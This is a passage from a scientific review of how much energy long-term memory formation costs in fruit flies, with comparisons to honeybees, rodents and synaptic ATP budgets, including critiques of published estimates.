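*When learning makes the Brain Hungry*, a news item from ESPCI Paris, where the laboratory is based, describes this as a brief "false hunger". It reports that flies formed weaker LTM if they had no food at the right time after training, and that artificially reactivating the sensor neurons was enough to restore consolidation. The weaker memory could be due to a shortage of either fuel or signal, but its restoration suggests that the signal was missing, since activating a few sensor neurons does not deliver sugar to the mushroom body.

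The doubled sugar intake, which in 2017 looked like a sign of how much energy LTM uses, may therefore have another cause. If training puts a sugar sensor into the state it has during a fast, a fly might overeat even if forming the memory used very little energy. The fly may also burn some of the extra sugar to build the memory. ESPCI Paris' *Postdoctoral position in Drosophila neurobiology*, an advertisement for a job in the laboratory, lists the effect of this eating drive on the rest of the body as a subject for future work.

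Experiments on food memories also suggest that sensing sugar can affect memory separately from burning it. In *Immediate perception of a reward is distinct from the reward's long-term salience*, flies learned to associate an odour with light when the light activated neurons carrying the sugar receptor Gr43a, even though no sugar was present. Activating the same neurons with heat did not produce this learning, so the pattern or strength of their activity may matter. These neurons include taste cells, so the result does not isolate the role of the sensor in the brain.

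Starved flies can normally consolidate a memory of food without sleeping. *Consolidation of Sleep-Dependent Appetitive Memory Is Mediated by a Sweet-Sensing Circuit* reports that when experimenters briefly activated the flies' sweet-taste neurons, six hours of sleep deprivation after training impaired the memory. The activation provided no calories, but it made consolidation depend on sleep.

### Insulin and the type of memory

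The experiments on larvae in *Insulin signaling represents a gating mechanism between different memory phases* separate insulin's effect from the food's. The larvae learned to associate an odour with an unpleasantly high concentration of salt. Those that had only water before training formed the larval equivalent of ARM, a memory that survived chilling. After an hour of eating sugar, larvae instead formed a memory that depended on protein synthesis and did not survive chilling.

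Neither an hour of eating yeast nor a day on high-calorie food caused this switch, which suggests that the larvae were not responding to their total energy supply. When the experimenters gave mushroom body neurons a faulty insulin receptor, larvae that had eaten sugar still formed ARM. Making the receptor permanently active caused larvae to form the kind of memory that chilling destroys, even if they had not had the hour of sugar.

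This is good evidence that insulin controls which memory a larva forms. Its relevance to LTM in adult flies is less clear, because adult LTM survives chilling and the larval memory does not. The chilling tests also measured memory only ten minutes after training, so they are better evidence of the memory's type than of how long it would last.

Chambers, Androschuk and colleagues (2015), in *Insulin signaling is acutely required for long-term memory in Drosophila*, studied adult flies. Those with reduced insulin signalling in their neurons remembered less a day after spaced training but performed normally after massed training. They were also worse at learning, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which a short heat treatment switched on a faulty insulin receptor about three hours before training. This again impaired memory after spaced training but had no obvious effect on learning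 or on memory after massed training. Those last two comparisons used only two scores per group, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

In adult flies, insulin seems to do more than control fuel use in the mushroom body. Disrupting insulin signaling in the ellipsoid body, where Plaçais and colleagues found no rise in pyruvate use, impaired memory after spaced training without affecting learning. Chambers and colleagues found that a marker of protein production rose in the surrounding brain region after spaced training, but not in flies with the faulty insulin receptor. Insulin may therefore support LTM there by helping neurons make proteins.

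Whether more insulin signalling improves memory is also unclear. Flies that made too much or too little CHICO, a protein that relays the insulin signal inside cells, had worse memory after spaced training. Yet Hirano and colleagues found that fed flies remembered better with one defective copy of the *chico* gene. A mild reduction in signalling may free CRTC, a protein that helps switch on genes, while leaving enough signalling to make proteins, whereas a severe reduction prevents both kinds of lasting memory. Although this is a guess, the results do rule out insulin acting as a simple on switch for LTM. *Insulin and Memory in Invertebrates* adds that flies need parts of the same pathway for short-term and intermediate-term memory.

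Energy reserves outside the brain also affect memory. *Octopamine integrates the status of internal energy supply* found that reducing glycogen, a stored form of sugar, in flies' muscles changed their short-term memory of food, but reducing it only in the fat body, the insect's main storage organ, did not. The brain evidently receives information about particular stores, so a fly's total reserves may not predict its memory well.

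### Memories that run on fat

In *Neuronal fatty acid oxidation fuels memory after intensive learning in Drosophila*, Pavlowsky, Silva and colleagues (2025) found that the memory flies form after massed training, anesthesia-resistant memory (ARM), depends on fatty acids as fuel. Lowering any of several proteins that mushroom body neurons need to burn fatty acids impaired this memory but left memory after spaced training intact. Glia make the fat and export it to the neurons in small particles. The expense view treats ARM as a low-energy substitute for long-term memory (LTM), but ARM may survive when experimenters slow pyruvate use because it uses this other fuel.

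Pavlowsky and colleagues also measured ATP use. They blocked the mitochondria with azide, as in the pyruvate experiments, and used a fluorescent sensor to track how quickly the remaining ATP fell. It fell faster after massed training than after separate odours and shocks, which means the neurons had been using more of it. Spaced training did not produce this effect.

So ARM does require extra energy, at least in the neurons that form it. The increase may still be negligible for the whole fly, because the mushroom bodies contain only about 4,000 of these neurons and even a large proportional rise in their ATP use might be a small part of the body's total. But the same reasoning applies to LTM. If these neurons use too little extra energy after massed training to shorten a fly's life, the expense view needs an explanation for why they use enough after spaced training. Pavlowsky and colleagues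 may have missed some of the ATP use, because they measured mainly in the cell bodies and the long-lasting rise in fuel use after spaced training occurs in the output fibres. LTM may also use energy elsewhere in the brain or body.

In another experiment, the group prevented mitochondria from dividing. The neurons' mitochondria grew larger and produced more ATP from fat, and the flies remembered better after massed training. Memory after spaced training became worse, probably because large mitochondria cannot travel easily along the output fibres. More energy can therefore improve ARM, as one would expect if energy supply limits performance. Extra pyruvate use, by contrast, allowed LTM to form after less training but did not improve it after the usual amount.

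The ketone bodies that sustain aversive memory in starved flies also come from fat. Silva and colleagues found that glia make them from their own fat stores, and that AMPK, an enzyme that responds to low energy, controls the release of the fat and the export of the ketone bodies.

| Condition | Fuel that memory depends on in mushroom body neurons | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fed, spaced training | Pyruvate, with a rise in use that lasts for hours | Comyn and colleagues |
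| Fed, massed training | Fatty acids | Pavlowsky and colleagues |
| Starved | Ketone bodies | Silva and colleagues |

Fatty acids and ketone bodies enter the mitochondria's energy-producing reactions after the step that the PDH complex controls. A starved fly could therefore keep its neurons supplied with ATP while sending little pyruvate through the PDH complex. If LTM specifically requires the pyruvate route, this would explain why a fly with enough energy to remember a shock for a day still does not form LTM. No experiment has shown that this is why starved flies lose LTM.

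Supplying more of one fuel can also leave less of the other, because glia can use sugar either to feed neurons or to make fat. Francés, Rabah and colleagues (2024), in *Diverting glial glycolytic flux towards neurons*, found that dopamine neurons release a stress hormone, Dh44, that limits fat production in glia. More sugar can then go to the neurons, but the glia store less fat to turn into ketone bodies later.

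### Whether starving flies lack fuel or a signal

The 2026 results suggest a new explanation for why starving flies stop forming LTM. Their fructose-sensing neurons are presumably responsive, but no sugar arrives to activate them, so the neurons do not trigger the release of thyrostimulin. On this explanation, the flies lack the signal that normally follows a meal, though they may have enough fuel for LTM.

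Several earlier results fit this view. Starved flies formed LTM without any food when experimenters switched on a few of their dopamine neurons. Plaçais and colleagues note that one of these neurons, MP1, also signals to the mushroom body through the DAMB receptor, which LTM requires, when a starved fly has eaten something with calories. Switching on these neurons may therefore have had the same effect on the mushroom body as a meal. A signal from food would also explain why Hirano and colleagues' flies formed LTM after a day's fast if they ate after spaced training.

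But the lack of a meal after training cannot be the only problem. Fed flies have no food during training either, and their dopamine neurons still produce the slow waves that LTM requires. In starved flies these neurons are already less active before training begins, so hunger must affect them before the flies miss the meal that would follow training. *Compensatory enhancement of input maintains aversive dopaminergic reinforcement in hungry Drosophila* reports that starved flies have a stronger memory of a shock immediately after training, and that this depends on AKH, a hormone that mobilises the body's reserves. Stronger input maintains the dopamine signal that the shock produces, so hunger has not simply disabled MP1. Hunger seems to suppress the slow waves while leaving the fly able to learn about danger.

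When experimenters forced starved flies to form long-term memory, the flies died about 30% sooner. This is the main difficulty for the idea that starving flies lack only the signal to form it, because supplying that signal should then do them no harm.

It is more plausible that both views are partly right. Starving flies stop forming LTM because signals shut it down before the fuel runs out, and forming it anyway would shorten their lives. Comyn and colleagues similarly describe a single gate that responds both to repeated experience and to the energy demands of LTM.

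It is still unclear which part of forming LTM does the harm. One could repeat the experiment that forced LTM in starved flies, but include some flies with too little PKCδ in the mushroom body to sustain the rise in pyruvate use. If those flies lived as long as the controls, the harm would depend on that rise or its consequences. If they still died early, the harm would not require forming a complete memory, and the 30% loss would be a poor measure of the burden of LTM.

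## How much energy one memory takes

Nobody has yet measured the energy a fly uses to form long-term memory. Girard and colleagues estimated it in two indirect ways, from the extra sugar flies eat after spaced training and from the hours of life they lose when they have no food or water. The estimates are about 40 and 110 millijoules (mJ, thousandths of a joule). A fly uses only about 25 mJ an hour, so either amount would be large for a fly. Estimates based on the chemistry of single synapses are millions of times lower.

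### The estimate from sugar

The first estimate uses the 2017 feeding experiment by Plaçais and colleagues, in which flies drank about twice as much sugar water as controls in the four hours after spaced training. The solution was 5% sucrose, and sucrose contains 16.2 kilojoules per gram. Girard and colleagues calculated that each trained fly took in an extra 42 mJ on average, the energy in about 0.05 microlitres of the solution. Some of this energy leaves the fly in its waste, and cells lose more as heat when they turn sugar into ATP. If 43% of the extra energy ends up in ATP, each fly gained roughly 20 mJ as ATP.

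The ±160 mJ that Girard and colleagues report is a standard deviation, so it describes how much individual flies differ rather than how uncertain the mean is. The experiment had more than 110 flies in each group, and the published test statistic implies a standard error of about 16 mJ and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 73 mJ, which excludes zero. A second feeding experiment in the same paper found an extra intake of only 19 mJ. Flies evidently do eat more after spaced training, but the amount is uncertain several-fold.

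It is less clear that the extra food matches the energy the memory uses, because what a fly eats in four hours is a poor guide to what it burns in that time. If trained flies ate twice as much as controls, the controls took in only about 42 mJ in four hours, while a fly at room temperature burns about 100 mJ. Part of the shortfall may be due to temperature, since these flies were at 18°C and flies use less energy when they are cool. Flies also eat much less than usual during their first few days of feeding from glass tubes.

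Mutant flies that cannot form long-term memory also eat more after spaced training, and the extra appetite may come from a sugar sensor that training makes responsive. Plaçais and colleagues say that what flies use the extra food for "remains unanswered". The 42 mJ is a reasonable measure of how much training increases appetite, but the memory could use much more or much less energy than that.

### The estimate from lost survival

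For the second estimate, Girard and colleagues multiplied the survival time that flies lost by the rate at which flies use energy. They put the loss at about 4.5 hours in two experiments, one of which Mery and Kawecki published in 2005. Girard and colleagues attribute the other to the 2017 feeding paper, but that paper describes no survival experiment, so they presumably mean the one that Plaçais and Preat published in 2013.

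The rate comes from Fiorino, Thompson and colleagues (2018), in *Parallelized, real-time, metabolic-rate measurements from individual Drosophila*. They put single flies in thin glass tubes and measured how much each fly's body heat warmed the glass. A fly gave off about 7 microwatts (µW), or 7 millionths of a joule per second. That is about 110 mJ over 4.5 hours, with an uncertainty that Girard and colleagues give as ±100 mJ.

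This figure includes all the energy released from food, even what cells lose as heat, so it is comparable to the 42 mJ of extra sugar, not the 20 mJ of ATP. It also depends on which flies are measured. Fiorino and colleagues found that resting flies of three common laboratory strains gave off between 3 and 7 µW per milligram of body weight, and they cite an earlier study that found 17. The flies in the survival experiments could easily have used energy at half or twice the assumed rate.

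Multiplying hours by a constant rate is also inaccurate because flies use less energy as their reserves shrink. Girard and colleagues allow for this by assuming that the rate depends only on how much reserve is left. A fly that has just spent energy on a memory is then in the same state as an untrained fly that has already starved for some extra time, Δt. The energy spent must lie between Δt times the lower rate after learning and Δt times the higher rate before it. Nobody has measured the rate after learning, but flies on a restricted diet use about 30% less energy, and a drop of that size would lower the estimate to about 80 mJ at most.

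### Correcting for chance deaths

Real flies do not all die at the moment their reserves reach zero, so Girard and colleagues use a hazard, the probability of dying in the next unit of time, which rises as reserves fall. The lost lifetime may then be shorter than Δt.

The correction is easy to derive. Let S(t) be the fraction of untrained flies still alive after time t, and let l be their average lifetime, which equals the total area under the curve of S(t). Trained flies start out Δt further along this curve. The fraction of them alive after time t is therefore S(t + Δt) / S(Δt), and their average lifetime is

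l′ = [l − (area under S from 0 to Δt)] / S(Δt).

If Δt is short, almost all the flies survive it. The area in the brackets is then close to Δt, and S(Δt) is close to 1 − h(0)Δt, where h(0) is the hazard at the start. Multiplying out and dropping the terms in Δt² gives

l′ ≈ l − Δt[1 − h(0)l].

Girard and colleagues print this equation with a plus sign before Δt, which would normally mean that flies live longer when they spend energy. They seem to have reversed two signs in an earlier step. The mistake does not affect their conclusion, because they treat the lifetime as getting shorter in the rest of their argument.

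If no fly is at risk of dying at the start, h(0) is zero and the flies lose exactly Δt. They lose nothing if the hazard never changes, because h(0)l is then 1 and a fly that has already starved for a few hours has the same expected remaining lifetime as one that has not. Real flies should fall between these extremes. For example, if untrained flies live for 26 hours on average and have a 1% chance of dying in the first hour, a loss of 4 hours would imply a Δt of about 5.4 hours.

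If flies die because they run out of energy, the observed reduction in lifespan therefore gives a lower bound on the energy spent. Girard and colleagues checked this with 1,000 simulated flies, each with reserves of 600 mJ. When they removed 100 mJ for learning, the average lifetime fell from 32.3 to 27.6 hours, and from that difference their method estimated that 95 mJ had been removed. This shows that the arithmetic works, but they chose the size of the reserves and the hazard themselves.

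Girard and colleagues then divide the total by the amount of information in the memory. A fly must store at least one bit, a choice between two options, to remember whether to avoid the odour. They allow ten bits, enough to pick out one odour from about a thousand. This gives about 10 mJ per bit, far more than a computer uses to store one. But nobody knows how much information a fly stores, and if it is only one bit, the figure rises to 100 mJ per bit. The total for the whole memory is safer to use because it doesn't depend on this assumption.

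### Whether death without water measures energy

The flies in both survival experiments had no water, which is a serious problem for the second estimate. Researchers usually test starvation and drying out separately. In *Metabolic Stress Responses in Drosophila Are Modulated by Brain Neurosecretory Cells*, for example, the experimenters checked for deaths every 12 hours among flies starved on a damp gel, but every hour among flies with neither food nor water.

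Flies that dry out die once they have lost about half of their body's water, according to *Cuticular hydrocarbons promote desiccation resistance by preventing transpiration in Drosophila melanogaster*, which found no difference between the sexes or between the strains studied. Larger energy reserves do not necessarily help. *Enhanced Sleep Is an Evolutionarily Adaptive Response to Starvation Stress in Drosophila* reports that flies bred to survive drying out had no more body fat than their controls, unlike flies bred to survive starvation.

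Glycogen stores energy and also holds water that the body can use once it breaks the glycogen down. Mosquitoes that had dried to death had almost no glycogen left, according to *Effects of larval growth condition and water availability on desiccation resistance*, and glycogen seems to matter in the same way in fruit flies. A fly that burned much of its glycogen to form a memory might therefore die of thirst sooner.

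In that case, multiplying the lost hours by 7 µW would give the wrong amount of energy, because the true amount would depend on how much water the fly lost for each joule it burned. Trained flies might also lose water faster for a reason unrelated to energy, such as excreting more.

### What 100 mJ would mean for a fly

Girard and colleagues do not compare their total with the energy a fly normally uses while the memory forms. A rough comparison suggests that 100 mJ is implausibly high. The extra feeding lasts for about four hours after training. Spread over that time, 100 mJ is 7 µW, so forming one memory would double the fly's metabolic rate. Fiorino and colleagues found that flies gave off only about 50% more heat when moving around than when resting.

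The increase would be smaller if the fly used the energy more slowly. Fuel use in the mushroom body stays high for at least eight hours after spaced training. Using 100 mJ over eight hours would be an increase of about 50%, and using it over 20 hours would be an increase of 20%.

The brain alone also seems unlikely to use this much energy. In *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants*, Perl, Coto and colleagues (2026) removed intact ant brains from the head and measured how much oxygen they used. In two species, the whole brain, which is several times heavier than a fruit fly's, used between 1.6 and 1.8 µW. Across the 11 species studied, the brain accounted for between 6% and 38% of the resting ant's energy use.

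If a fly's brain uses 38% of its energy, the top of that range, it runs on about 2.7 µW. Doubling the whole brain's energy use for four hours would then take less than 40 mJ, and Plaçais and colleagues found faster fuel use in the mushroom body but no change in the two other groups of brain cells they tested. This estimate relies on measurements from ants, which may differ from flies, and removing a brain may change how much energy it uses. Still, if forming a memory takes 100 mJ, most of that energy is probably used outside the brain.

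### Adding up the chemistry of a synapse

Karbowski estimated how much ATP each step in changing a synapse uses. His figures are for a rat neuron's dendritic spine, the tiny bump that forms the receiving side of an excitatory synapse.

| Process | ATP molecules per minute in one spine |
|---|---|
| Attaching phosphate groups to proteins | 310,000 to 910,000 |
| Moving receptors | 8,200 |
| Rebuilding the internal skeleton | 8,100 |
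| Pumping out calcium | 6,000 |
| Replacing worn-out proteins | 3,700 |
| Recycling transmitter and other signalling | 4,500 |
| All of these together | 340,000 to 940,000 |
| Fast signalling through the same synapse | 8,400,000 |

Adding and removing phosphate groups accounts for nearly all of the total. A spine has about 10,000 proteins in the dense patch beneath its membrane. Karbowski assumed that a tenth of them become highly active during plasticity, and that each active site on a protein gains and loses a phosphate group 300 times a minute. Each cycle uses one ATP molecule, so the total is about 300,000 ATP molecules a minute if each protein has one active site, or about 900,000 if it has three.

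Karbowski's figure of 4 to 11% of fast signalling comes from this total. He estimates that plasticity accounts for 1 to 9% of all energy use in the rat's cortex, and concludes that storing information in synapses takes rather little energy.

These figures are uncertain, mainly because researchers have measured the rate of phosphate cycling for only one of the main proteins, CaMKII. If 30% of the proteins became active instead of 10%, the total would roughly triple. Karbowski calculated that if every protein were active at every site, the upper limit, plasticity would use 15 million ATP a minute, nearly twice as much as fast signalling.

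### A gap of seven orders of magnitude

Girard and colleagues used Karbowski's work to check their own estimate. They calculated that one synapse would use 9 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) in an hour, based on a figure of 3 million ATP per synapse per minute. A change in 1,000 synapses would use 9 nanojoules (billionths of a joule). They write that this is three orders of magnitude below their estimate of 100 millijoules from the flies' behaviour. But 100 millijoules is about 11 million times 9 nanojoules, so the gap is seven orders of magnitude.

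Even this comparison overstates the synapses' energy use, because Karbowski's figure of 3 million ATP a minute is for a hypothetical case in which every protein in the patch is active at one site. His typical figures are three to nine times lower.

Reasonable changes to the assumptions do not close the gap. At Karbowski's upper limit, 1,000 synapses would use about 2 microjoules over a full day, still only about a 50,000th of the 100 mJ needed. At 9 picojoules each, 11 billion synapses would be needed to use 100 mJ in an hour. If they all belonged to the roughly 4,000 neurons of the mushroom bodies, each neuron would need nearly 3 million changing synapses, far more than any known neuron has.

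Making new proteins seems to take too little energy to explain the missing amount, although LTM depends on them and Karbowski counted only routine replacement. Joining two amino acids takes about four ATP, and the patch contains about 10 million amino acids, so building all of its proteins from scratch would use roughly 3 picojoules, less than the phosphate cycling. This estimate leaves out the energy for reading genes and carrying proteins to the synapse, but those steps would have to use millions of times more than building the proteins to account for the missing energy.

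The rat figures apply only loosely to the fly, because fly synapses are built differently and much of the fly's memory consists of weakened synapses, while Karbowski mostly used data on strengthening. Using proportions avoids the need to count fly synapses. If plasticity took 9% of the energy of a brain that runs on 2.7 µW, it would use about 3.5 mJ in four hours. The 9% is the top of Karbowski's range, applied here to every synapse in the brain, and the result is still about 30 times less than 100 mJ.

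Girard and colleagues say that the two kinds of estimate are "not inconsistent" because the synapses may account for only part of the energy, but a gap of seven orders of magnitude would mean that they account for almost none of it.

### Where the missing energy could go

The simplest explanation is that much of the estimated energy cost isn't real, since the feeding estimate may reflect appetite and the survival estimate thirst. The two estimates agree to within a factor of three, which Girard and colleagues find encouraging, but both have such wide errors that the agreement could easily be a coincidence.

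Another possibility is that synapses use energy in ways that Karbowski left out. He notes that some recent estimates of the energy needed to maintain neurons are much higher than his, particularly for rebuilding the internal skeleton and making new membrane. Those estimates come from brain slices and apply to whole neurons, so it is unclear how much of the energy is used for plasticity.

Neurons might also become more active while a memory consolidates. Girard and colleagues suggest replay, in which the brain repeats its activity from learning. In Karbowski's figures, signalling uses roughly 10 to 25 times as much energy as plasticity, so a few hours of replay could easily use more than the synaptic changes. But replay would have to involve a large part of the brain to use tens of millijoules.

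The extra energy could also be used in the rest of the body. Training might change a fly's hormones, its muscle tension or the rate at which it breaks down its reserves. Trained flies did not move around more than controls in the first four hours, so extra movement in that period can't explain the energy use. Massed training does not shorten flies' lives, even though Pavlowsky and colleagues found that it also raises ATP use in the mushroom body, which is one reason to look outside that region.

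The total energy a memory takes also depends on how long energy use stays raised. Karbowski's model of a synapse and a later one by Karbowski and Urban (2024), in *Cooperativity, information gain, and energy cost during early LTP in dendritic spines*, suggest that nearly all the extra energy goes into the learning itself, and that energy use returns to normal while the memory is still strong. But both models cover only the early phase of LTP. In flies, fuel use stays raised for hours after training, so the increase probably supports something these models leave out.

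### Honeybees drink more but do not clearly burn more

In the most direct test so far, Watrobska, Codd and colleagues (2026) measured what honeybees drank and how much carbon dioxide they gave off after forming a long-term memory (*No detectable evidence for metabolic costs of long-term memory formation in honeybees*). They held each bee in a small tube and paired an odour with a drop of sugar water eight times, ten minutes apart. The bees still responded to the odour three days later.

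In the first experiment, the bees could drink sugar water and plain water for the next 20 hours. Trained bees drank 11.35 microlitres more sugar water than controls (95% confidence interval 4.16 to 18.55), or about 1.3 times as much. They did not drink more plain water.

This result is weaker than it looks. About 75 bees started in each group, but only 30 trained bees and 28 controls provided data for the full 20 hours. When the researchers compared rates of drinking instead, which let them include the other bees, the difference was no longer significant. The controls had the same amount of sugar at the same times but never smelled the odours or entered the apparatus, so those experiences could have made the trained bees drink more. Bees that remembered the odour well also drank no more than those that remembered it poorly.

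The amount is also suspiciously large. The sugar water was 40% sucrose, so the extra drink contained nearly 90 joules, about 2,000 times the extra energy that flies took in. A honeybee weighs only about 100 times as much as a fruit fly, so learning one odour would have to take about 20 times as much energy per gram in a bee, which seems unlikely. Bees can store sugar water in their crop without digesting it, so they may never have burned much of the extra.

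In the second experiment, Watrobska and colleagues measured carbon dioxide from groups of five bees before training and up to 72 hours afterwards. They started with 23 groups of trained bees and 21 groups in each of two control conditions. In one control condition, the bees were given the odour and the sugar five minutes apart. In the other, they were given only the sugar.

| Time after training | Trained bees | Odour and sugar apart | Sugar only |
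|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | +15% | +4% | +4% |
| 4 hours | −1% | −18% | −28% |
| 24 hours | +8% | −2% | −2% |

The trained bees gave off more carbon dioxide each time, but the difference was not statistically significant. In one version of the analysis, their output changed by 9.58 percentage points more than that of the sugar-only controls (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 19.25). The interval barely includes zero, so the result does not rule out an effect of memory. But the interval makes it very unlikely that memory doubles the metabolic rate in bees, as 100 mJ in four hours would imply it does in a fly.

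The measurements could easily have missed a smaller effect. If forming a memory took a bee 100 mJ, the estimate for a fly, its metabolic rate would rise by a few per cent at most, because a bee uses much more energy to begin with. Measuring five bees together also hides differences between them. The extra drinking appeared about five hours after training, between the second and third measurements, so a brief rise in metabolic rate at that time could have been missed. By 72 hours so many bees had died that only seven groups remained.

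### Experiments that could settle the question

The most useful experiment would be to measure the heat that single flies give off after spaced training, massed training, and odours and shocks presented separately. Fiorino and colleagues' instrument can detect a change of about 0.1 µW, and an extra 100 mJ over four hours would raise a fly's heat output by about 70 times that amount. Even an extra 2 mJ over the same period should be detectable, although experimenters would have to test many flies to average out individual differences. They could also use the cameras to exclude periods when a fly was moving. *Mitochondrial sirtuin 4 shapes the intestinal microbiota of Drosophila* reports four-hour recordings of heat from individual flies with a commercial instrument, so other laboratories could attempt this experiment.

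Girard and colleagues also suggest varying how much the flies learn. If two memories used twice as much energy as one, the energy would probably be going into the synapses. If the second memory added little to the energy used, it would be more likely that training switches the brain or body into a state that uses more energy regardless of how much the fly learns.

To find out how much of the energy the brain uses, researchers could remove the brains of trained flies and measure their oxygen use. *α-synuclein impairs autophagosome maturation through abnormal actin stabilization* describes measuring the oxygen use of single fly brains. However, a brain outside the body no longer receives hormones, so it might not maintain a change that depends on them. *Brain energy metabolism as an underlying basis* describes measuring carbon dioxide from one bee at a time, which would avoid averaging over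 groups.

The survival experiment also needs repeating with water. If flies that had formed LTM still died sooner when they could drink, thirst could not be the reason, and the hours of survival they lost would be a much better guide to the energy they had used. Measuring the fat, glycogen and water left in each group some hours after training would also show what the trained flies had used up.

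## Food shortage and plasticity in mammals and other animals

A fruit fly survives only a few days without food. Mice and people survive longer, so they may have less reason to stop forming lasting memories when hungry. Few researchers have repeated the fly experiments in other species. Most have instead cut the brain's fuel supply directly, underfed animals without testing their memory, or trained well-fed animals and looked for harm afterwards.

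### An energy sensor that blocks late LTP

Late LTP needs new proteins, as LTM does in flies. Potter, O'Riordan and colleagues (2010), in *Metabolic Regulation of Neuronal Plasticity by the Energy Sensor AMPK*, tested whether late LTP also fails when energy is short. They kept slices of mouse hippocampus alive in a glucose solution and added 2DG, a glucose-like molecule that slows glycolysis. ATP in the slices fell by half. After rapid bursts of pulses, the synapses strengthened as much as in untreated slices, but the effect began to fade after about an hour. By three hours it was 10% as large as in untreated slices, or 30% with a different pattern of pulses. 2DG did not change ordinary transmission between neurons.

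The enzyme AMPK links the fall in ATP to the loss of late LTP. When a cell uses ATP faster than it can recharge it, AMP, a spent form of the molecule, builds up and helps activate AMPK. AMPK then slows processes that use a lot of energy. It slows protein production by inhibiting mTOR, a group of proteins that normally promotes it. AMPK activates a second group of proteins that restrains mTOR, and it also modifies one of mTOR's own components. In untreated slices, but not in those with 2DG, the bursts of pulses activated the enzymes that mTOR uses to speed up protein production.

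This could still mean that the neurons had too little ATP to make the proteins. But when Potter and colleagues added a drug that inhibits AMPK, late LTP returned with 2DG still present. A second, chemically unrelated inhibitor had the same effect. Conversely, AICAR, a drug that activates AMPK by mimicking AMP, cut late LTP to 11% of normal. Assuming that the inhibitors did not raise ATP, the slices had enough energy for late LTP, and AMPK was preventing it. Similarly, starved flies formed LTM without extra food once experimenters activated a few of their dopamine neurons.

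Metformin, a diabetes drug that also activates AMPK, blocked late LTP when it was present only during the stimulation. It had no effect if the experimenters washed it out just beforehand or added it five minutes afterwards. If memory in a living animal works the same way, a meal some time after learning would come too late to help. In Hirano and colleagues' experiments, however, flies formed a lasting memory after a mild fast only if they ate after training.

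Potter and colleagues cite evidence that AMPK affects memory in live rats too. Injecting AICAR into the hippocampus weakened long-term memory, while injecting glucose improved spatial memory and reduced AMPK activity. But these experiments used brain injections rather than food deprivation, and halving the ATP in a slice may be much harsher than what a hungry mammal's brain experiences.

AMPK can also support lasting synaptic change. *Butyric Acid Precursor Tributyrin Modulates Hippocampal Synaptic Plasticity* describes its role as controversial. In that study, the fatty compound tributyrin turned early LTP into late LTP, and an AMPK inhibitor prevented this. In starved flies, AMPK in glia helps supply the ketone bodies that sustain aversive memory. Whether AMPK supports or suppresses memory may depend on the cell and on what activated it.

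### Underfed mice see less precisely

In *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022) limited the food of adult male mice for two to three weeks until the mice weighed 15% less. They then recorded from neurons in the visual cortex while the mice watched a film of natural scenes. The currents that excite these neurons were 29% smaller than in well-fed mice. Since neurons use ATP to pump out the ions that carry these currents, they calculated that the synapses used 29% less ATP. They confirmed the direction of the change with a fluorescent ATP sensor. When they stopped the cells from making ATP, the remaining supply ran down more slowly in the underfed mice.

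Each receptor channel let less current through, but the neurons fired as often as before because their resting voltage was closer to the level at which they fire, and a given current changed their voltage more. But random fluctuations in voltage also set off more pulses. A neuron in the visual cortex normally responds best to edges at a particular angle. In the underfed mice, the range of angles that made a neuron fire was 32% broader, and the mice were worse at telling similar images apart.

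This saves energy on signalling rather than on memory. If plasticity in the mouse uses 4 to 11% as much energy as fast signalling, as Karbowski estimated for the rat, cutting that signalling by 29% would save roughly three to seven times as much as stopping plasticity. A mammal that needs to save brain energy therefore has better options than giving up lasting memory.

Padamsey and colleagues let all the mice eat until they were full before recording, so a shortage of fuel at that time cannot explain the change. The change seems to depend on leptin, a hormone that fat cells release in proportion to body fat. Underfed mice had less leptin, and giving them more restored the precision of their visual responses. As in the fly, the brain responds to a signal about energy reserves and starts saving energy before it runs out of fuel.

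Females seem to be more resistant. Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2024), in *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, had to cut females' food by 39%, and males' by 27%, to make them lose 15% of their weight. When food is short, females lose less fat than males and more of other tissues, such as muscle, bone and the reproductive organs. Their leptin therefore fell much less.

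| After a 15% loss of body weight | Males | Females |
|---|---|---|
| Leptin in the blood | −72% | −28% (not significant) |
| Activated AMPK in visual cortex | 2.9 times normal | 1.4 times normal (not significant) |
| ATP use during a film | −24% | −12% (not significant) |
| Selectivity for angle | −27% | −13% (not significant) |

On every measure, females changed in the same direction as males, but by less. Each comparison included only 6 to 11 underfed females, so the experiments could easily have missed a real effect of that size, which Padamsey and colleagues say they cannot rule out. The safer conclusion is that females save less energy than males, rather than none.

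The AMPK result is the most relevant to memory. Underfed males had nearly three times as much activated AMPK in their visual cortex, and activating AMPK blocks late LTP in slices of hippocampus. These mice might therefore also be worse at forming lasting memories, but both studies measured vision.

### Rats need stored sugar to keep a memory

Astrocytes, unlike neurons, store a small reserve of sugar as glycogen. Suzuki, Stern and colleagues (2011), in *Astrocyte-neuron lactate transport is required for long-term memory formation*, tested whether rats need this reserve to remember. They gave each rat a shock when it entered one compartment of a box, and later timed how long it waited before going in again. They also injected DAB, a drug that stops cells from breaking down glycogen, into the hippocampus of some rats.

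An hour after training, these rats remembered the shock as well as the others. A day later they had forgotten it, and a reminder shock did not bring the memory back. They learned normally when trained again, so DAB had not damaged the hippocampus. It had no effect when given a day after training. LTP also faded in anaesthetised rats given DAB. Their synapses strengthened at first but were back to normal within 75 minutes.

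Training nearly doubled the lactate around the cells of the hippocampus, and DAB prevented the rise. Injecting lactate together with DAB restored both memory and LTP. Suzuki and colleagues also reduced the number of transporters that carry lactate out of astrocytes, which again caused amnesia. Lactate reversed the amnesia, but glucose with the same energy content did not.

Glucose should do just as well as lactate if neurons only need calories, so that difference suggests that lactate might act as a signal, or that neurons might need a fuel their mitochondria can use quickly. The second explanation is more likely, because Descalzi, Gao and colleagues (2019) found in *Lactate from astrocytes fuels learning-induced mRNA translation in excitatory and inhibitory neurons* that pyruvate or a ketone body, both of which mitochondria can burn, could replace lactate in restoring the memory. They concluded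 that lactate provides energy for making new proteins after learning.

Blocking glycogen breakdown can impair working memory as well as lasting memories. *Lactate Produced by Glycogenolysis in Astrocytes Regulates Memory Processing* reports this in rats performing a spatial task, and in this case glucose did reverse the impairment. According to *The Role of Brain Glycogen in Supporting Physiological Function*, day-old chicks use up brain glycogen when they learn, apparently in part to make the transmitter glutamate, so glycogen may be more than a fuel.

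These experiments are good evidence that lasting memory in rats depends on extra fuel at the time of learning, but much weaker evidence about the effects of hunger on memory. The rats were not short of food, and a drug that blocks glycogen breakdown in one part of the brain may have effects that fasting never has.

### Nematodes and wasps with too little food

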